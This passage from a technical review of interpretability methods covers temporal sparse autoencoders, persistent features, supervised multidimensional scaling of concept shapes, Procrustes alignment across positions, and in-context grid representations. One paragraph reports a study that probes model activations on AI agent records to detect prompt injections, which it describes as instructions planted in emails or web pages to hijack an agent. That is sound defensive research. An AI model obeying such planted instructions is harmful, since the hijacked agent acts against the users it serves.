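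The organisation of the codes does suffer. Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform along the text to split activations into a slowly changing and a quickly changing part, each with about half the energy. They then compared each part with the SAE codes using centred kernel alignment, which measures agreement between two tables of similarities. The codes scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part. When they clustered the codes from a children's story, the clusters mostly grouped repetitions of the same word, wherever they came in the plot.

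Someone who inspects features one at a time may never notice this. It matters to anyone who uses the distance between two SAE codes to measure how much their meanings differ, because that distance will mostly reflect which words the two tokens are.

### Splitting an activation into predictable and new

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation $x_t$ into a part that the context accounts for and a part that is new at the current token.

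1. A linear map followed by a ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, turns $x_t$ and all earlier activations into codes.
2. An attention layer compares the code at *t* with the earlier codes and forms a weighted combination of them. This gives the predicted code $z_{p,t}$, which need not be sparse.
3. The method subtracts the predicted part, $Dz_{p,t}$, from the activation.
4. An ordinary SAE step encodes the remainder with a few features, giving the novel code $z_{n,t} = \sigma\!\left(D^{\top}(x_t - Dz_{p,t})\right)$, where σ keeps only the largest entries.
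5. The reconstruction is $D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$, and the sparsity constraint applies only to the novel code.

The independence assumption now applies only to the new part of each code, so the complete codes can be correlated across tokens. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even the new parts may be related from token to token.

The predicted part is meant to be a projection, which makes the remainder perpendicular to it. For example, if the context points along (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 4), the predicted part is (3, 0) and the new part is (0, 4). After training on Gemma-2-2B, the overlap between the two parts was −0.02, so they were close to perpendicular. As with the 80% figure, "predicted" is too strong a word, because the current activation helps determine the weights on the past.

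On web text, the predicted part made up 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance on its own, compared with 66% for the novel part. Lubana and colleagues interpret the predicted part as a slow signal that sets the general level, while the novel part follows the changes. A large vector common to all texts would produce the same pattern, since it adds length without adding variance. That possibility matters because the predicted part's share of the length is one reason to think context dominates the activation.

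In Llama-3.1-8B, the novel part often dominated during training and made the predicted part useless, until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. Even then, the predicted part did not dominate at layer 26 of 32. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next word, in which case ordinary SAEs might suit late layers better than they suit middle layers.

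### Tests on stories, garden paths and dialogue

To test whether the predicted code follows events, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt scene changes and mark where each event began. In Gemma-2-2B, predicted codes were much more similar for tokens in the same event than for tokens in different events. Novel codes and SAE codes had low similarity in both cases. The predicted code also scored 0.75 with the slow part of the activations, about twice as high as any SAE.

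Some of the similarity between predicted codes follows from how they are computed. Each is a weighted average over earlier tokens, so the codes for two neighbouring tokens average over nearly the same set. Tokens in the same event also tend to be closer together than tokens in different events, so any code that changes smoothly along the sequence would be more similar within events than between them. A running average of ordinary SAE codes would be a useful comparison.

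Luo and colleagues tried such an average on another task. They joined passages of exam questions from different subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject from a BatchTopK SAE's codes for Gemma-2-2B. The probe's AUROC was 0.79 with all the SAE's features, and 0.91 with a running average of the same codes, weighted towards recent tokens. Smoothing alone can reveal slowly changing information that is harder to detect in individual tokens' codes, so a smoother code doesn't require a new theory of representation.

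Garden-path sentences are a harder test because they first suggest the wrong grammatical structure. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun until "the boat" shows it is the verb. Lubana and colleagues used 50 such sentences and unambiguous versions of them, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes within each subject, verb and object phrase and compared the averages. The similarities between predicted codes were nearly the same in both versions, and clustering grouped "man" with "the boat". The SAE codes changed a lot between versions, and their clusters matched the misleading structure.

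The claim that the method parses these sentences correctly goes further than this. Attention is causal, so the activation at "man" can't depend on "the boat". But the predicted code at "boat" is partly built from the code at "man", which makes the codes for the two phrases more similar regardless of the grammar. Similarity across the two versions doesn't prove much either, since a code that was insensitive to the wording would pass the same test. A stronger experiment would change the structure while keeping the words and their order fixed, and check that the code changes too.

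The researchers trained the methods on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, then applied them to the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations with the instruction-tuned version. They plotted the codes with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and keeps neighbouring points together where possible. Only the predicted codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, and they also changed gradually from early to late positions. Individual conversations followed much straighter paths in these codes than in SAE codes.

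Speaker and position are correlated here because most conversations had only one exchange within the 350 tokens, with the user's words first and the assistant's after. A code that contained only position would therefore separate the speakers fairly well. Conversations with many short turns would remove this correlation, because each speaker would appear both early and late.

The approach has some support outside these three tests. Predicted codes recover arrangements of words that a model learns from context alone. In the grid experiment, replacing the predicted code changed the model's next-word predictions as intended for four of the nine words. This is the only experiment in which Lubana and colleagues changed a code and saw the model's behaviour change as a result.

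### Asking neighbours to agree

A simpler approach keeps the ordinary SAE and adds a term to its objective. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) assume that meaning changes slowly over a text while grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and train them to reconstruct as much of the activation as they can on their own. The other 80% reconstruct the rest.

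They then encourage the high-level code $z_t$ to resemble the code at the preceding token. For a batch of *N* pairs of neighbouring tokens, the extra loss for pair *i* is

$$-\log \frac{\exp s\!\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\!\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\right)},$$

where *s* is the cosine, together with a matching term in the other direction. The loss is low when a token's code is closer to its own predecessor's than to those of tokens from elsewhere in the batch. This comparison matters. If the loss only rewarded similarity, a code that never changed would be perfect.

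In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, probes on Temporal SAE codes identified a token's subject and source question better than probes on ordinary SAE codes did, with little or no loss on parts of speech. When the researchers joined unrelated texts, the most active features switched at the boundaries, although a few stayed active in later text where they no longer fitted. Adding high-level features to the model's activations also produced a better balance between steering success and coherent text, as judged by a language model.

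Reconstruction was slightly worse, with 94% of the variance explained instead of 95% in Pythia-160M, and 75% instead of 76% in Gemma-2-2B. The choice of token pairs also affects what the features represent. Pairing each token with a random one from the preceding 25, instead of its immediate neighbour, raised probe accuracy for the question by 0.11 but lowered it for parts of speech by 0.10.

Training rewards high-level features for staying the same, so their smoothness is weak evidence that the model's own representation is smooth. The better evidence is that subject became easier to read even though training never used subject labels. In tests by Luo and colleagues, high-level features did not persist clearly longer than low-level ones, which is a reason to doubt the fixed division between the two.

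### Giving each feature its own memory

Luo and colleagues let training decide how long each feature should last. Their Persistent SAE first computes a sparse activation $a_j^{(t)}$ for feature *j*, as usual. It then updates a running state,

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)},$$

and reconstructs the model's activation from the states of all the features. Training sets each $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999. A feature gets a high value only if carrying it forward helps to reconstruct later tokens, so the objective needs no extra term for smoothness.

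Most features decayed quickly. The median λ in Pythia-160M was about 0.13, so 87% of an activation enters the state at once and only about 11% is left at the next token. A small group of much slower features tended to reflect broad topics, such as cosmology or cancer research. These were active more often at punctuation and conjunctions, while fast features were active more often at nouns. Larger models generally had slower features, with the median λ rising to 0.34 in Pythia-12B.

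The Persistent SAE's main advantage is that it concentrates slow content in a few identifiable features. On the joined exam passages, its slowest 0.5% of features identified the subject with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.54 for a random 0.5%. With all features, it reached 0.83, while a plain running average of BatchTopK codes reached 0.91. But the running average's reconstruction explained at most 33% of the variance, compared with 73% for the Persistent SAE.

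The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B when Luo and colleagues trained all four methods on the same number of tokens. The explanation score measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where the feature is active.

| Method | Addition to an ordinary SAE | Variance explained | Parameters (millions) | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | None | 0.73 | 75.5 | 0.87 |
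| Temporal SAE | Similarity between neighbouring tokens | 0.70 | 75.5 | 0.86 |
| Persistent SAE | A memory length for each feature | 0.73 | 75.5 | 0.89 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Attention over earlier tokens | 0.62 | 1,111.6 | 0.78 |

The explanation scores for the Temporal and Persistent SAEs are flattering because Luo and colleagues used the best-scoring group of features for each. Over all its features, the Persistent SAE scored 0.85, and its slow features scored 0.79. The weak reconstruction from Temporal Feature Analysis also conflicts with the results of Lubana and colleagues, whose version matched ordinary SAEs after training on about twice as much data. The method may need more training. The difference in size is harder to dismiss.

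Persistent SAEs have drawbacks that the table doesn't show. They must be trained on continuous stretches of text. Also, although about 23 features become active at each token, the state contains about 560 non-zero entries in Gemma-2-2B, most of them small leftovers. When Luo and colleagues let the decoder use only the largest 20 entries, explained variance fell to 0.69, compared with 0.72 for BatchTopK.

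One of their experiments tested whether a probe trained at one token position still works at later ones. They ran records of AI agents through Gemma-2-2B. The agents had encountered either harmless text or a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in an email or web page to hijack the agent. They trained the probe at the last token of the suspicious text, then used it without retraining to detect the injection up to 350 tokens later. Accuracy fell towards chance with ordinary SAE codes and with fast features, but the signal lasted longer with slow features.

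The memory in the formula can't be the whole explanation. The slowest Gemma feature among the examples that Luo and colleagues describe has a λ of 0.918, so an activation halves every eight tokens and falls to 0.02% of its original value after 100. For such a feature, a signal 350 tokens later must come from the feature becoming active again, presumably because the model itself still carries the information. Luo and colleagues also expect both the memory and this reactivation to contribute. Since they did not fit new probes at the later tokens, the failure of the other codes doesn't show that the information was gone.

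### Position, vector length and the first token

In ordinary text, later tokens have more text before them. If activation statistics differ between token 50 and token 500, the difference could come from the preceding text or from positional information encoded in the activations.

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) found directions in XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages, that encode token position in much the same way across languages. Activations plotted along these directions formed spirals, curves and, in layer six, an almost perfect torus. Someone who didn't know the token positions might mistake these shapes for concept manifolds.

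Unlike the models in the rest of this literature, XLM-R fills in missing words using text on both sides and adds a learned position vector to every token at the input. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 bring in position through attention instead, so they may not contain the same shapes as XLM-R. In all three models, though, a smooth path along a text may reflect only how many tokens came before.

A position vector that was the same in every text would make the activations at one position more alike and lower *d*(*t*). It would also raise autocorrelation if nearby positions had similar vectors. It would probably affect the explained share less, because that variance is measured across texts at one position, where the vector is constant.

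The shuffled surrogate used by Lubana and colleagues can't separate the effects of position and context, since shuffling finished activations removes both. The spliced documents used by Luo and colleagues separate them better because their tokens have ordinary positions but a broken context. Persistence due to position alone should have remained after splicing, but most of the persistence disappeared. Another way to separate the two effects would be to place the same passage after unrelated text of different lengths.

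Changes in vector length affect cosines and raw projections differently. A cosine stays the same if the whole activation gets longer, but it can fall when only the part outside the concept direction grows. Suppose an activation has a component of 8 along a concept direction and a remaining component of 6. Its length is 10, so its cosine with the concept direction is 0.8. If the remaining component grows to 15, the length becomes 17 and the cosine drops to 0.47, even though the component along the concept direction is still 8. The raw projection stays at 8 in this case, but it rises if the whole vector gets longer. Reporting the cosine, the raw projection and the length together makes it easier to see what caused a change.

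The start of a text needs separate treatment. Many models put the same special marker before every text, and because attention is causal, the marker's activation is identical each time. All the cosines at that position are therefore 1, so any curve that includes it starts at *d*(*t*) = 1, the minimum. The first token is also often an attention sink with a very large activation. Luo and colleagues excluded the opening marker when they trained their SAEs. A rise in dimension is more informative if it continues long after the first few tokens.

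Subtracting each position's average activation over many texts removes any position vector that the model adds. It doesn't correct for rotation of the concept direction across positions, as in one version of the shop example. Detecting that rotation requires comparing several values of the concept at each position.

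## How can the shape of a concept be compared between positions and contexts?

A model's activations for the seven days of the week might form a circle at one token and keep the same arrangement, but shifted, at a later token. Checking this requires a measure of how well activations fit a shape and a way to match the shapes at the two positions.

### From a hypothesis about shape to a score

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) test shapes that the researcher chooses in advance. Their method, Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling (SMDS), needs prompts with numerical labels *y*, such as a date's position in the year on a scale from 0 to 1.

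1. Choose a distance $d(y_i, y_j)$ between labels. This states the hypothesis. For a circle, it is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius one, $2\sin(\pi \min(\delta, 1-\delta))$, where $\delta = |y_i - y_j|$.
2. Build the ideal layout. Put the squared distances in a matrix *D* and compute $B = -\tfrac{1}{2}HDH$, where *H* subtracts the average of each row and column. *B* holds the dot products between the ideal points, measured from their centre. Its leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the coordinates *Y*.
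3. Learn a linear map *W* from the activations to that layout by regression. With the centred activations as the rows of $X_c$ and a small penalty α on large weights,

$$W = Y^{\top} X_c \left(X_c^{\top} X_c + \alpha I\right)^{-1}.$$

4. Apply *W* to prompts that the regression did not use, and score the misfit as stress:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \left( \lVert W x_i - W x_j \rVert - d(y_i, y_j) \right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d(y_i, y_j)^2}.$$

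The third step is the first to use the activations. The months of the year can illustrate how the choice of distance matters, with January labelled 0, February 1/12, and so on up to 11/12 for December.

| Hypothesis | January–February | January–July | January–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Circle | 0.52 | 2.00 | 0.52 |
| Clusters by season | 0 | 1 | 0 |

December and January are as far apart as possible if a model represents the months in order along a line, next to each other if it represents them on a circle, and at the same point if it clusters them by season.

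If we use only January, April, July and October, and their activations have two entries and lie exactly on a circle, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the circle hypothesis has a stress of 0. If October's held-out activation is at (0, −0.5) instead, its distances to the other three months are too short and the stress rises to 0.03. The line hypothesis fits worse even when the activations lie exactly on the circle. The best linear map places January and April at one point and July and October at another, which gives a stress of 0.2 (without the penalty).

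The example makes the method look more decisive than it is, because real activations have thousands of entries. If four centroids don't all lie in one plane, some linear map sends them to any layout, and the same is true of 12 centroids that span 11 dimensions. A line, a circle and a random order could then all fit the averages perfectly. The scatter around the averages, the penalty, and any labels missing from the training prompts still distinguish these layouts. A low stress shows that a linear map can read the labels, but it is weaker evidence that the activations themselves lie in the shape being tested.

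### Dates at three places in a prompt

Tiblias and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A typical prompt had three sentences like "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January.", each with a different name and date, followed by "The first person that took a bus was". The label was the correct person's date. The researchers fitted a separate map at the last token of that date, at the last token of the prompt and at the name in the answer.

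In early layers, the date token had the clearest layout. In later layers, the layout also appeared at the last prompt token and the answer, but with noticeably higher stress. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that later tokens accumulate more context, which makes the shape noisier.

The layout at the last token seems to depend on the layout at the date token. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, adding noise to the date token in the first layer, restricted to two directions found by SMDS, lowered accuracy and broke up the circle at the last token, although later layers still formed a rough version of it. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

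Changing the question changed the shape of the date representations at the last token. With a "first person" question, the dates lay on a circle. With "The only person that moved the lawn in fall is", they formed four clusters, one per season, in the same kind of context. Tiblias and colleagues take this to mean that the model transforms the circle of dates into the arrangement needed to answer the question. The choice of arrangement can't happen at the date tokens, because the question comes after them.

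The clusters have a simpler explanation. The label is the season of the correct person's date, and the question names that season, so the last token could form four perfect clusters by attending to the season word, such as "fall", a few tokens back, without using anyone's date. The best layer for the seasons was layer 2 of 28, where a model is more likely to have copied a word than to have compared three dates. The question about a "cold month" has the same problem. A better test would keep the day of the year as the label under both questions and check whether dates within one season move closer together.

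### Close scores and what they are worth

Tiblias and colleagues warn that rival shapes often get similar scores. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each score is −log *S*, where *S* is the stress, so higher is better. A score of 2.3 means a stress of about 0.1, and 6.9 a stress of about 0.001.

| Shape | Date | Season | Time of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 6.31 | 0.72 |
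| Semicircle | 2.15 | 6.55 | 0.96 |
| Circle | 2.27 | 6.52 | 1.21 |
| Clusters | 0.46 | 6.85 | 0.89 |
| Best shape, shuffled labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

For dates, the circle beat the semicircle by a stress of 0.10 to 0.12. Clusters could not fit dates well because the layouts had three dimensions, which allow at most four equally spaced clusters, while dates take up to 365 values. For seasons, every shape fit almost perfectly. With only two values, warm and cold, the line, semicircle and clusters got identical scores.

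In cross-validation, the winning shape was often statistically indistinguishable from the second to fourth. Tiblias and colleagues then resampled the data 500 times, which produced a significant winner for every task except the one with two values. But resampling the same prompts more often narrows the error on the average score without making a small difference more important. For the time of day, for example, the circle wins clearly but hardly beats shuffled labels. The researchers found no organised layout for this task at the last prompt token, though there was a clear circle at the time expression. Each of these prompts also gave the current time in the same format, and the researchers suspect that the two times interfere.

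The shuffled labels are also a weak control for shape. The shuffle must have mixed labels across prompts, which destroys all information about the label, because renaming the four seasons would have left the cluster score unchanged. A stricter control would rename the values consistently, for example by counting every March as October, so that the labels stay readable and only their order is wrong. If the circle still fit well, the good score would have come from readable labels rather than from a circle.

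Better fit also went with higher accuracy, but only in the three Llama instruction models (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), which answered better than chance. The rank correlation was 0.51 for those models and −0.03 across the three main models. On dates, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had the best fit of any model (3.27) but got 36% right, where guessing gives 33%, so a model can evidently represent dates in a neat circle and fail to use it. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llamas had nearly the same fit on dates, 2.50 and 2.48, but got 81% and 39% right. Much of the positive correlation may come from differences between tasks, because questions about seasons, temperature and parts of the day have very high fit scores and are mostly among the easier ones.

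### Words displaced by context

SMDS describes the layout of many values at one place. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) follows each word from one context to another. It covers 23 base models of roughly 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from six families (Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2, DeepSeek and Pythia).

One study treats a concept as a cloud of activations, with one point for each context in which its word occurs. For each of 40 nouns, such as "belief" and "carpet", it took the activation at the word in 100 Wikipedia passages. For most pairs of models, centred kernel alignment between the two models' clouds stayed above 0.7 at matching depths. So if a word's activations in two contexts are close together in one model, they tend to be close together in another.

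To isolate the effect of context they switched to short templates. The neutral one was "Thinking of the following concept: *w*." Five others drew attention to a category, perception, a situation, feelings or general knowledge, as in "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by *w*." The displacement of word *w* in context τ is

$$\phi(w, \tau) = r(w, \tau) - r(w, \tau_0),$$

where *r* is the activation at the word and $\tau_0$ is the neutral template. About 1,000 words give a field of 1,000 arrows. If a context only added a fixed vector, all of them would be the same.

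The arrows do not all point in the same direction. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues give figures, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, the leading principal component explained only 7 to 15% of the variance in the arrows' directions. The mean squared angle between an arrow and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, so a typical angle was 38 to 50 degrees. Hu and colleagues conclude that no single vector describes the effect of a context.

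The same figures also point to a large common shift. In a space of thousands of dimensions, random arrows would be almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, but an arrow at 45 degrees to the average direction has half its squared length along it. The 7 to 15% is consistent with this because principal component analysis subtracts the average first. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that most of the effect of context on weekdays was a shift that all seven days shared.

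The variation that remains after the common shift is partly systematic. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest, and most of the variation between words has some other source.

The displacements also have a structure that transfers between models. Hu and colleagues split the words into 80% for training and 20% for testing. To predict how a test word moves in Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged Llama's own displacements for the training words, but took the weights from Qwen2.5-7B:

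$$\hat\phi^{\text{Llama}}(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\, \phi^{\text{Llama}}(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}.$$

Here $s_j$ is the cosine between the displacements of *w* and $w_j$ in Qwen. If "hope" moves like "wish" in Qwen, the formula predicts that it also moves like "wish" in Llama, whichever direction "wish" moves there. The formula takes only these cosines from Qwen, so the two models can have different numbers of dimensions. The predictions beat shuffled weights and random vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, even after subtracting the average displacement. However, neither baseline contains any information about meaning. Weights based on ordinary word similarity would be harder to beat, since all models might simply move similar words in similar ways.

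This study compares contexts by measuring each displacement between activations from two separate prompts, and in both prompts the word comes just before the final full stop. The results give good reason to expect a concept's activations to move when the surrounding text changes, but they can't show how the activations move from token 50 to token 500 of the same document.

### Every position against every other

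SMDS and displacement fields suggest a general test for that. Fit a map at position *t*, apply it without refitting at position *s*, and record the error for every pair. With $W_t$ and the average activation $\bar{x}_t$ from position *t*, and $Y_i$ the ideal point for prompt *i*, a suitable error is

$$E(t, s) = \frac{\sum_i \left\lVert W_t\left(x_s^{(i)} - \bar{x}_t\right) - Y_i \right\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert Y_i \rVert^2}.$$

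The score is 0 when the map places every prompt on its ideal point, 1 when it does no better than always predicting the centre, and above 1 when it does worse. The map can be an SMDS layout or an ordinary probe, and a similar table works for the spline curves used in manifold steering. Here is an invented result for the weekday at three tokens of the same prompts, in one layer.

| Fitted at | Applied at the day | Applied at the next word | Applied at the last token |
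|---|---|---|---|
| The day | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.10 |
| The next word | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| The last token | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.07 |

The errors on the diagonal are low, so a linear map can read the weekday at all three tokens. The day and the next word share a format for this information, but the last token holds it in a different format.

Stress would be a poor choice for the off-diagonal entries because it compares only distances between points. If every day moved one place round the circle, the stress would stay at zero even though the map would decode Monday as Tuesday. Stress also ignores a shift that moves every point by the same amount. Recomputing $E(t, s)$ with $\bar{x}_s$ in place of $\bar{x}_t$ shows how much of the error such a shift causes.

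The table need not be symmetric. Suppose a feature such as topic varies at the last token but not at the day token. A probe fitted at the last token learns to ignore topic and may work at both positions, but a probe fitted at the day token has no variation in topic to learn from, so it may fail at the last token.

Existing studies fill in parts of such tables. Luo and colleagues tested a prompt-injection probe at later tokens, which gives one row. Li and colleagues took probes from several formatting tokens and tested them at the final colon, which gives one column. Tiblias and colleagues refitted their map at every site, so their scores belong on the diagonal. These scores show that dates have a readable layout at both the date and the last token, but not that the two layouts use the same directions.

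*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) gives a similar full table for grammatical phenomena instead of positions. It trains probes on each phenomenon and tests them on the others, at two regions of the sentence. At the critical region, where a violation shows, probes were on average 14.0% more accurate on their own phenomenon than on others, compared with only 6.6% at the final region. How well a probe appears to generalize can therefore depend on which region of the sentence is used.

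Positions in such a table should be defined by role or by distance from the word that introduces the concept, and every cell should use the same held-out prompts and layer.

### A shape that has moved or deformed

A high error off the diagonal leaves open whether the old shape has moved elsewhere in activation space or become a different shape. Procrustes analysis can tell these apart. As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes it, the basic version takes two sets of paired points and finds the orthogonal matrix, a rotation or reflection, that brings one set closest to the other. Such a matrix preserves all distances and angles. A fuller version, which *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) uses to compare patterns from language models and human ratings, also allows a shift and a uniform change of size:

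$$\min_{c,\,R,\,b} \left\lVert X_s - \left(c\, X_t R + \mathbf{1} b^{\top}\right) \right\rVert^2.$$

The rows of $X_t$ and $X_s$ are the centroids of the same concept values at the two positions, *R* is the orthogonal matrix, *c* is the change of size and *b* is the shift. Subtracting each set's average and then taking the singular value decomposition $X_t^{\top} X_s = U \Sigma V^{\top}$ gives $R = UV^{\top}$. The remaining error is deformation or noise.

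Take the four months again, with two possible arrangements at the later position.

| Month | Position *t* | Later, moved | Later, deformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (5, 7) |
| April | (0, 1) | (3, 5) | (4.5, 5) |
| July | (−1, 0) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| October | (0, −1) | (7, 5) | (5.5, 5) |

In the first arrangement, the circle is shifted by (5, 5), doubled in size and rotated by 90 degrees. Procrustes undoes all three changes and leaves no error. A map fitted at *t* would fail badly, and even after correcting for the shift it would decode January as April. In the second arrangement, the circle has become a narrow ellipse. The best Procrustes fit is a circle of radius 1.25, which leaves 26% of the variance unexplained.

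An affine map, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate, would fit both arrangements perfectly. So would a new SMDS map, because *W* can turn an ellipse back into a circle. This is another reason why low stress at two positions doesn't establish that the shape is the same at both.

Rotation alone can remove much of the difference between two sets of representations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models trained separately on different languages. Matching their representations directly retrieved the right counterpart 0.2% of the time, and matching them after a single rotation raised this to 88.7%. The rotation also reduced the mean squared error from 2.258 to 0.689, so the shapes were similar but not identical. An affine map reduced the error further, to 0.439, but did worse at retrieval than the rotation, so a lower error does not always mean a better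 alignment.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, turn the distinction into a series of steps. They gave models the same texts or images under two different questions, such as the topic of a story and its emotion, and took the activations at the last token of the prompt. Then they fitted five kinds of map from one set to the other, each more flexible than the one before, and measured on held-out items how much each step added:

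- a shift;
- a rotation or reflection with a uniform change of size;
- separate scaling along each aligned axis;
- any affine map;
- a small neural network, for changes that no affine map can make.

In the three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three vision-language models, the shift explained the most, followed by the affine step and then rotation. To test whether the maps affected the models' answers, Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the activation under one question with its mapped version and let the model continue. A shift alone changed the answers substantially, but the affine map was the first to nearly reproduce the new question's arrangement of items, such as emotions grouped together, because shifts and rotations leave the relative distances between items unchanged. So a new question mostly moves the representation, but it also deforms it in a way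 that brings the arrangement into line with the question.

These results, like Hu and colleagues' displacements, compare prompts at a single position. The method would also work for two positions in one text if each pair consisted of the activations for the same concept value at the two positions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* notes that Procrustes needs paired points and equal numbers of dimensions, which two positions in one layer of one model provide. What counts as "the same shape" depends on the choice of map. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, report that numbers keep stable relations across tasks while occupying different subspaces, and that linear maps largely transform one subspace into another. Linear maps can stretch shapes, so this second result by itself would fit both the deformed months and the moved ones.

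Procrustes can also mislead when shapes are very regular. Four equidistant season clusters match any other four equidistant clusters, however the seasons are paired, so a perfect alignment is little evidence that the model has kept their relations. Seven weekdays with slightly uneven gaps are a better test because the gaps have to match too. With so few points, the data also determine the rotation only within the few dimensions that the centroids span. To test whether the rest of the activation space has rotated with the centroids, one can fit the rotation on weekdays and apply it to months.

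## How does an arrangement of concepts form as context accumulates?

Models learn the circle of weekdays in training, but they can also arrange words in a pattern that exists only in the prompt, which lets researchers follow the pattern as it forms. The best-known example is the grid experiment by Park and colleagues. Its pictures are easy to reproduce, but researchers disagree about whether the model has learned a map or the pictures are a side effect of copying.

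### Words on a hidden grid

The experiment places 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid. Words are neighbours if they are side by side or one above the other. A random walk starts at one word and keeps moving to a random neighbour, which produces text such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model sees only this text. Its accuracy is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would give an average accuracy of about 0.19.

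Park and colleagues also used a honeycomb and a ring. For the ring, they used a list of random neighbouring pairs as the text instead of a walk. They started the walks at different words so that every word appeared in the 50-token window used for the centroids.

With enough text, the first two principal components of the centroids at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B resembled the grid. Earlier layers still reflected ordinary meaning. When a ring placed "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, their representations were fairly close at layer 6 and almost opposite by layer 26.

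Weekdays behaved differently because they already have a strong arrangement. When the researchers put the days on a ring in a shuffled order, the usual circle stayed in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. A plot of only the first two components would have missed the new ring.

### Measuring the layout with Dirichlet energy

Dirichlet energy measures how far apart neighbouring words are in activation space. If $h_i$ is the centroid of word *i*, it is

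$$E = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{neighbours}} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2.$$

Park and colleagues' main formula counts every pair in both directions, which only doubles the result. In a row of three words, apple–bird–milk, apple and milk are not neighbours.

| | Scattered | Scattered, half the size | In order on a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bird | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
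| Milk | (0, 3) | (0, 1.5) | (4, 0) |
| Energy | 16 + 25 = 41 | 10.25 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Same sum over all three pairs | 50 | 12.5 | 24 |
| Ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

Shrinking the scattered words cuts the energy to a quarter without improving their arrangement, and if all three had the same activation, the energy would be zero. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, by Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, avoids this problem of scale by using the ratio in the last row. For three words in a line, the lowest possible ratio is a third. On the 4×4 grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbours, so unrelated activations would give a ratio of about 0.2, and the lowest possible is about 0.04.

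Park and colleagues point out that the energy never fell to zero in their experiments, so the words had not collapsed to a single point. They also repeated the measurement after standardising the activations and got similar but noisier curves.

### The layout comes before the accuracy

As the text grew, the energy fell to its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues found the same sequence in Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy rose slowly at first and then more steeply, and the steeper phase began later on larger grids. In a later replication on the 4×4 grid, Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens.

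Park and colleagues conclude that the model first reorganises its representations, which then allows it to predict well. They suggest it does something like minimising the energy. They also prove that if a set of activations has the lowest possible energy while still spreading out in several directions, plotting its leading principal components reproduces the graph. The theorem explains why low energy comes with grid-like plots, but it would apply whatever process had lowered the energy, so it doesn't show that the reorganisation enables prediction. The timing doesn't prove this either, since a side effect can appear before the behaviour it accompanies.

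They did test a simple form of copying, in which the model predicts perfectly once the current word has appeared earlier. If the words were drawn at random, the expected accuracy after *l* tokens with *n* words would be

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}.$$

With 25 words, copying that works perfectly after one earlier appearance would give 87% after 50 tokens. Neither this curve nor one that required two earlier appearances matched Llama's two phases. This rules out perfect copying after one or two appearances, but copying that becomes more reliable with repetition could also rise slowly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, an October 2026 study that ran the task on models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, uses the point where the model could first copy an observed successor as a reference and notes that this is not an upper limit on learning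 the graph.

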